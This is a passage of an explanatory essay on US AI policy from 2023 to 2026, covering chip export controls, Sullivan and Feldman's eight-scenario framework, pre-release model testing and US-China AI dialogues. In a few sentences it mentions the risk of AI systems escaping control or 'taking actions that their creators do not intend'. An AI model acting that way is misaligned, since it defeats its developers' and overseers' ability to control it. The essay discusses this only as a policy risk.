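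The authors wrote that companies should also help the state judge risks. They reported that several leading AI researchers thought it plausible or even likely that "a single malicious user" could one day use AI to engineer a deadly new pathogen. Others feared that powerful systems used by well-meaning people might cause catastrophic accidents "by taking actions that their creators do not intend." The essay, which came from the Biden camp, described loss of control explicitly, but only in that sentence. The authors then discussed unemployment, concentrated economic power and biased medical software.

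Even so, Buchanan and Collins relied on voluntary testing. The AI Safety Institute had survived under Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and some companies were giving it access to new models before release. It had also worked with the Department of Energy and Anthropic to check whether frontier models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. Buchanan and Collins wanted more of this work, with higher standards and more rigorous tests. They raised sweeping regulation only for "a hypothetical world in which a single AI user can cause catastrophic harm", where the government would have to consider it even if it harmed innovation. They did not say what test result would show that a single user could cause such harm, or who would decide.

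Their own historical example supports a firmer policy. They hoped AI would develop as American railroads did in the nineteenth century, with private companies building and the government setting sensible safety rules, including those on air brakes and couplings. Congress made both compulsory in 1893, after thousands of railroad workers had died.

In the essay, Buchanan cited Anthropic's estimate of the power it and its competitors would need, then immediately disclosed that he advised AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. The estimate may well be right, and officials in both parties agreed that data centers were short of electricity. But most of what the government would provide under the bargain is what AI companies were already asking for, and they would have found little of what they had to do in return hard to accept.

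### A bigger lead and more caution

Kahl, Buchanan and Collins all wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China and to guard against an AI catastrophe. These aims can conflict if competition leads to a race to the bottom on safety.

Buchanan and Collins answered that officials cannot regulate well what they do not understand. Working more closely with the companies would teach officials how reliably AI systems follow instructions, how the systems handle dangerous tasks and whether they help attackers more than defenders. Buchanan and Collins claimed only that this would give Washington "a fighting chance" of making the right decisions. The argument is reasonable, since a government that knew nothing about the models would probably write bad rules, but understanding a model does not give officials the power to restrict it. Under a voluntary system, a company could release a model even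 if government testers found that it could help someone design a pathogen. Closer ties might also make officials more reluctant to object, because a Pentagon that depended on a company's models would want the next one soon.

Chivvis suggested to Kahl that perhaps the United States should go more slowly, because most of what it could lose to China in AI was important but not catastrophic, while some of the safety risks were catastrophic. Kahl replied that competition between states and between companies was too deeply rooted for either country to slow down, and that he saw no chance of it under Trump. He thought falling behind also carried catastrophic risks, above all a war over Taiwan, which large numbers of cheap drones might help to deter. He expected any real slowdown to follow a disaster, such as a cyberattack that shut down hospitals. But he said that China's weakness in chips "gives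 us time" and that nobody needed to speed the race up.

He hoped to use some of that time for talks with China, whose leaders, he pointed out, are "obsessed with control" and do not want AI that escapes it. Biden's officials had repeatedly sought talks about AI safety, but by Kahl's account, Beijing treated each conversation as a favor and asked for something in return, such as an end to the export controls that preserved the American lead. Like Kissinger and Allison, Kahl thought that limits on AI would be hard to verify.

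The administration wanted to sell chips to China, arguing that the controls were costing America customers and influence. If Chinese companies could buy good American chips, Nvidia would earn the money and Chinese developers would go on using American technology, while the United States kept its best chips for itself. Buchanan had conceded part of this in 2020, when he warned that cutting off chips could help China build its own industry. Huang added that Huawei was catching up anyway. Kahl called this claim "ridiculous". Huawei's best AI chip was 60 to 70 percent as good as one Nvidia released in 2022, and Huawei would make several hundred thousand of them in 2025, while Nvidia would ship 7 million chips. China still could not buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and US controls limited its supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

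Kahl's figures make the administration's argument look much better for sales to the Gulf or Africa than for sales to China. Gulf and African countries can choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and a sale may decide whose technology they use. A sale to China adds to the compute of a rival that is short of it. These sales could be large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licenses that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The licenses probably cover more AI chips than Huawei made in 2025, though the records list the chips as approved, not shipped.

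## 2026: Jake Sullivan on superintelligence, chips and cooperation with China

Sullivan went on to teach at Harvard. His first Foreign Affairs essay since leaving office came out in January 2026, and he wrote it with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argued that people who disagree about AI policy are often making different assumptions about AI itself. Those who want Washington to concentrate on frontier research assume that breakthroughs will build on one another and that rivals will struggle to copy them. Those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman declined to say who was right and offered a way to plan for several futures. Sullivan had tried something similar in office. In 2022 he organized a simulation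 in the White House Situation Room of an AI arms race with China, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*

### Three questions and eight worlds

The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, which Sullivan and Feldman define as AI that far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which might be very good at math or coding but poor at judgment, and would stop improving for a while.

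They then ask how hard it is to catch up with another country's breakthrough. Catching up is easy if a rival can steal model weights, train good models on older chips or use distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). It is hard if the best results also depend on hardware, expertise and data that a rival cannot easily reproduce.

The last question is whether China is racing to the frontier or spending its money elsewhere because it expects it can copy American advances later and sell them cheaply.

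The three questions have two possible answers each, which makes eight possible worlds. The table lists Sullivan and Feldman's advice for each world, with a blank where they offer none.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Export controls | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten to the limit of what the government can enforce, together with allies | Work with China to avoid loss of control; perhaps agree to limit development |
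| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | | Pace development so that safety keeps up; regulate sensibly |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has its own chips and systems; otherwise a way to buy time | Strengthen cyber and biological defenses; work with allies and China to keep the technology from rogue states and terrorists |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | | Use a short lead to build defenses and safeguards against loss of control |
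| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Still valuable, if they do not hinder American sales abroad | Worry less about loss of control and more about biological, cyber and military misuse |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | | Focus on safety and accountability; spread safe systems |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful | Publish or widely license safe versions of key systems |
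| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | | |

Sullivan is much more direct about safety here than he was in 2023. He and Feldman name accidental escalation, misuse and loss of control as risks, and in World One they put talks with China about loss of control at the center of policy. They suggest that both countries might limit development until their safety systems caught up. They expect such a deal to be fragile, because each side would distrust the other, have trouble verifying the other's compliance and gain a great deal by cheating.

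Sullivan and Feldman say that in the same scenario, Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", a national effort with military-style secrecy. That secrecy would make a deal with China even harder to verify, and they do not say whether the government should try the project or the deal first.

They give no advice on export controls for any of the four worlds in which China is not racing. This is a gap, since China might be holding back only because it cannot get enough chips. If so, lifting the controls could start the race.

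They also argue that the controls amount to "an implicit subsidy" for American firms, because holding back Chinese competitors raises those firms' value and steers private money toward them. That is true of the companies that build models, but Nvidia, which loses Chinese customers, has seen it differently.

Chip controls also do little about models that are already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points. This matters most in Worlds Three and Seven, where copying is easy.

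### A worked example

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose a "base case", the world they think most likely, and to test each policy against it. They also advise checking how the policy would do in the other worlds, especially the most dangerous ones. The essay contains no probabilities, so the numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

Suppose an official puts the probability of superintelligence at 0.5, the probability that catching up is hard at 0.6, and the probability that China is racing at 0.7, and that the three are independent. World One then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. World Five has the same probability, because bounded progress also has a probability of 0.5. Sullivan and Feldman back export controls outright in these two worlds, which total 0.42. They doubt the controls in Worlds Three and Seven, which have a probability of 0.14 each and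 total 0.28. The worlds in which China is not racing make up the other 0.30.

The official's view of superintelligence doesn't affect these totals. Worlds One and Five differ only on that question, so together they add up to 0.6 × 0.7. Two officials could disagree completely about superintelligence and still agree that chip controls are worth having, though they might disagree about how strict the controls should be.

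But the answers are not independent. Sullivan and Feldman write that China's choice will depend partly on what its leaders think about the other two questions. The effect could go either way:

- Chinese leaders might see no need to race if they can easily copy. Say they race with probability 0.9 when catching up is hard and 0.4 when it is easy. The overall chance of a race is still 0.7, but the worlds that favor controls now total 0.54 and the worlds that cast doubt on them total 0.16.
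- Chinese leaders might give up if catching up looks too hard. Say they race with probability 0.5 when it is hard and are certain to race when it is easy. The overall chance is again 0.7, but the totals are now 0.30 for controls and 0.40 against.

So an official could be right about all three original probabilities and still reach the wrong conclusion about chip controls.

The controls also affect the answer to the second question. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that Washington can make catching up harder by tightening them or easier by loosening them. An official therefore cannot work out the odds of catching up before choosing a policy, because the odds depend on the policy.

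None of the three questions is about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe. Sullivan and Feldman write that in World One, "whoever develops and controls" the best systems could gain lasting advantages, which assumes that the winner can control them. If the winner could not, a crash program to build them first would only bring disaster sooner.

The essay says that officials might add an axis for "beneficial superintelligence and dangerous superintelligence" if superintelligence came within reach. By then, Washington would probably have already chosen between racing and restraint. The essay also calls for intelligence agencies to watch for changes along the three axes, such as a shift in Chinese investment, but its plan gives no agency the job of watching for signs that AI models are becoming harder to control.

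### "The Tech High Ground"

Sullivan's second essay of the year, *The Tech High Ground* (2026), is a program for a future administration. It offers no new theory of AI but covers far more of the economy. Sullivan argued that Americans had wanted to be first with each invention, while China had wanted to produce on a huge scale and control the materials and parts that other countries need. He wrote that the contest between them "has no end date"; Kahl had made a similar point in January.

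Sullivan set out four aims, which he called areas of high ground:

- an industrial base that can both invent advanced technology and manufacture it in quantity, with help from allies;
- a military that adopts new technology fast enough to deter a war, especially over Taiwan;
- a "democratic digital order", in which most of the world runs on American technology with high safety standards and protections for privacy;
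- a stable relationship with China, with enough cooperation to prevent a race to the bottom.

AI matters to all four. For example, Sullivan wanted more AI and robots in American factories and proposed a government effort modeled on Operation Warp Speed, which produced Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

His main safety proposal was to put AI systems through standard tests before release, to learn how they work and how they might fail in real use. He wanted the United States to lead the international bodies that write such standards. But he did not say who would run the tests, whether companies would have to take part or what would happen to a model that failed.

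Sullivan wrote that people who think safety holds America back "have it backward." He argued that companies and officials hesitate to adopt technology they do not trust, so better safety should help AI spread faster. He offered no data, but the argument is plausible for a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system. It is less convincing for a company building a frontier model, because a company that finds a dangerous flaw just before release has to fix it or hold the model back, and both take time.

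Sullivan wanted Americans to agree on rules for using AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons. He likewise admitted that these rules would make military competition harder, because rivals were unlikely to follow them, but he thought they were essential anyway. This position is stronger than claiming that safety has no drawbacks, because it still holds if the drawbacks turn out to be large.

Sullivan warned that reckless competition with China "could lead to dangerous proliferation or loss of control." He argued, quite hopefully, that a stronger United States would have more leverage to negotiate agreements on risk. On The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast, he summed up Biden's later China policy as "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry closely, and said he thought it could survive even the arrival of very powerful AI.

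### Did the chip controls backfire?

Sullivan opposed any loosening of the chip controls, saying it would surrender one of the biggest advantages the United States and its allies had. Critics say the controls backfired by driving China to build its own chip industry. Sullivan replied that Chinese leaders had made building one a top priority, and had put a great deal of public money into it, before anyone in Washington considered the controls.

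His reply answers only part of the charge, because the controls could have sped up China's effort even though they did not start it. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to look elsewhere, and its orders help domestic chipmakers grow.

The production figures support Sullivan's position so far. At a Harvard forum on October 5, 2026, he said China was making only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Kahl gave roughly similar figures for 2025. If the controls had created a serious competitor, its output should be higher four years later.

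But the United States restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips. The limits on chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, while the limits on machines make it harder for them to supply those customers. Low output may therefore mean that the limits on machines are working, and the critics could still be right about the limits on chips. Nobody can observe how many chips China would be making without the restrictions.

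Another of Sullivan's figures is more troubling for his policy. He said smuggling and remote access (renting computing power on chips in other countries) raised China's effective share from 4 percent to nearly 40 percent. The Crimson's report gives no basis for the estimate, and in January Kahl had put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at about 10 percent. The two men may have been measuring different things. But if Sullivan's number is even roughly right, China gets most of its AI computing power from foreign chips, and the controls' main weakness is that Chinese companies can get around them.

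In November, the Trump administration's Commerce Department responded to that weakness by announcing new controls that cover remote access. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls them the most serious attempt yet to close the loopholes but says significant ones remain.

Sullivan could still lose the dispute. He and Feldman wrote that if China built a workable alternative to American computing technology, chip controls would become "essentially useless" in World Three. The low production figures suggest that China has not yet built one.

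### Early access to models

Seven weeks after "The Tech High Ground" appeared online, the Trump administration moved toward testing AI models before release with an executive order on June 2, 2026. The order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers with unreleased models, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a plan to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

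Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had most of what a workable system would need, except that it was not mandatory. In practice, companies had less choice than this suggests. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Biden's officials had used export controls to keep chips from China, but the Trump administration was now using them to decide when an American company could offer its own product.

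In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The think tank considers the arrangement "voluntary" in name only.

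This is more power over releases than Sullivan had asked for, but it would not achieve what he wanted from testing. A secret test cannot reassure a foreign government or a hospital that an American model is safe, so it will not speed adoption as he described, and it cannot become an international standard. A test of cyber capabilities measures the danger of misuse, but it would not necessarily reveal that a model was likely to escape its developers' control.

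### Talks with China

Cooperation with China also went further than many observers expected. Palmer (2026) argued in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* that the leaders had fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it. Ten days later, in September, the two governments announced a deal on AI. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thought the countries could cooperate without trust or consensus.

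The result was closer to Singer's view. After Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

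The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not superintelligence in Sullivan and Feldman's sense. The White House said China had agreed to use the term. In *Urgent* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

At the Harvard forum ten days later, Sullivan estimated that the United States led China at the frontier by "somewhere in the order of six months or so." Kahl had given the same figure in November 2025. Sullivan credited the lead mainly to better access to chips, but he warned that the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which neither country takes the necessary steps on safety because each is so intent on winning. A six-month lead would leave little time to pause if a model failed a safety test.

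Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", meaning limits on how fast the most advanced AI develops. He did expect some form of diplomacy before the period ended.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is much broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep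 humans in charge of military AI*. A person could be "involved" by approving a long list of targets in a few seconds without checking any of them.

The Shenzhen talks went ahead even though the United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. That supports Sullivan's view that Washington can compete and cooperate with Beijing at the same time. But neither summit produced a known agreement to limit how fast either country develops AI, which is the kind of agreement World One would require.

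### Essays by other officials

Former officials have continued to write about AI in Foreign Affairs. Around the beginning of December, Jim Mitre, Kahl's co-author and a former Pentagon official, published an essay there on America's difficulty in turning technical breakthroughs into a real lead. RealClearPolitics' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) lists the essay. A search found no AI essay in the magazine by a serving Trump official.
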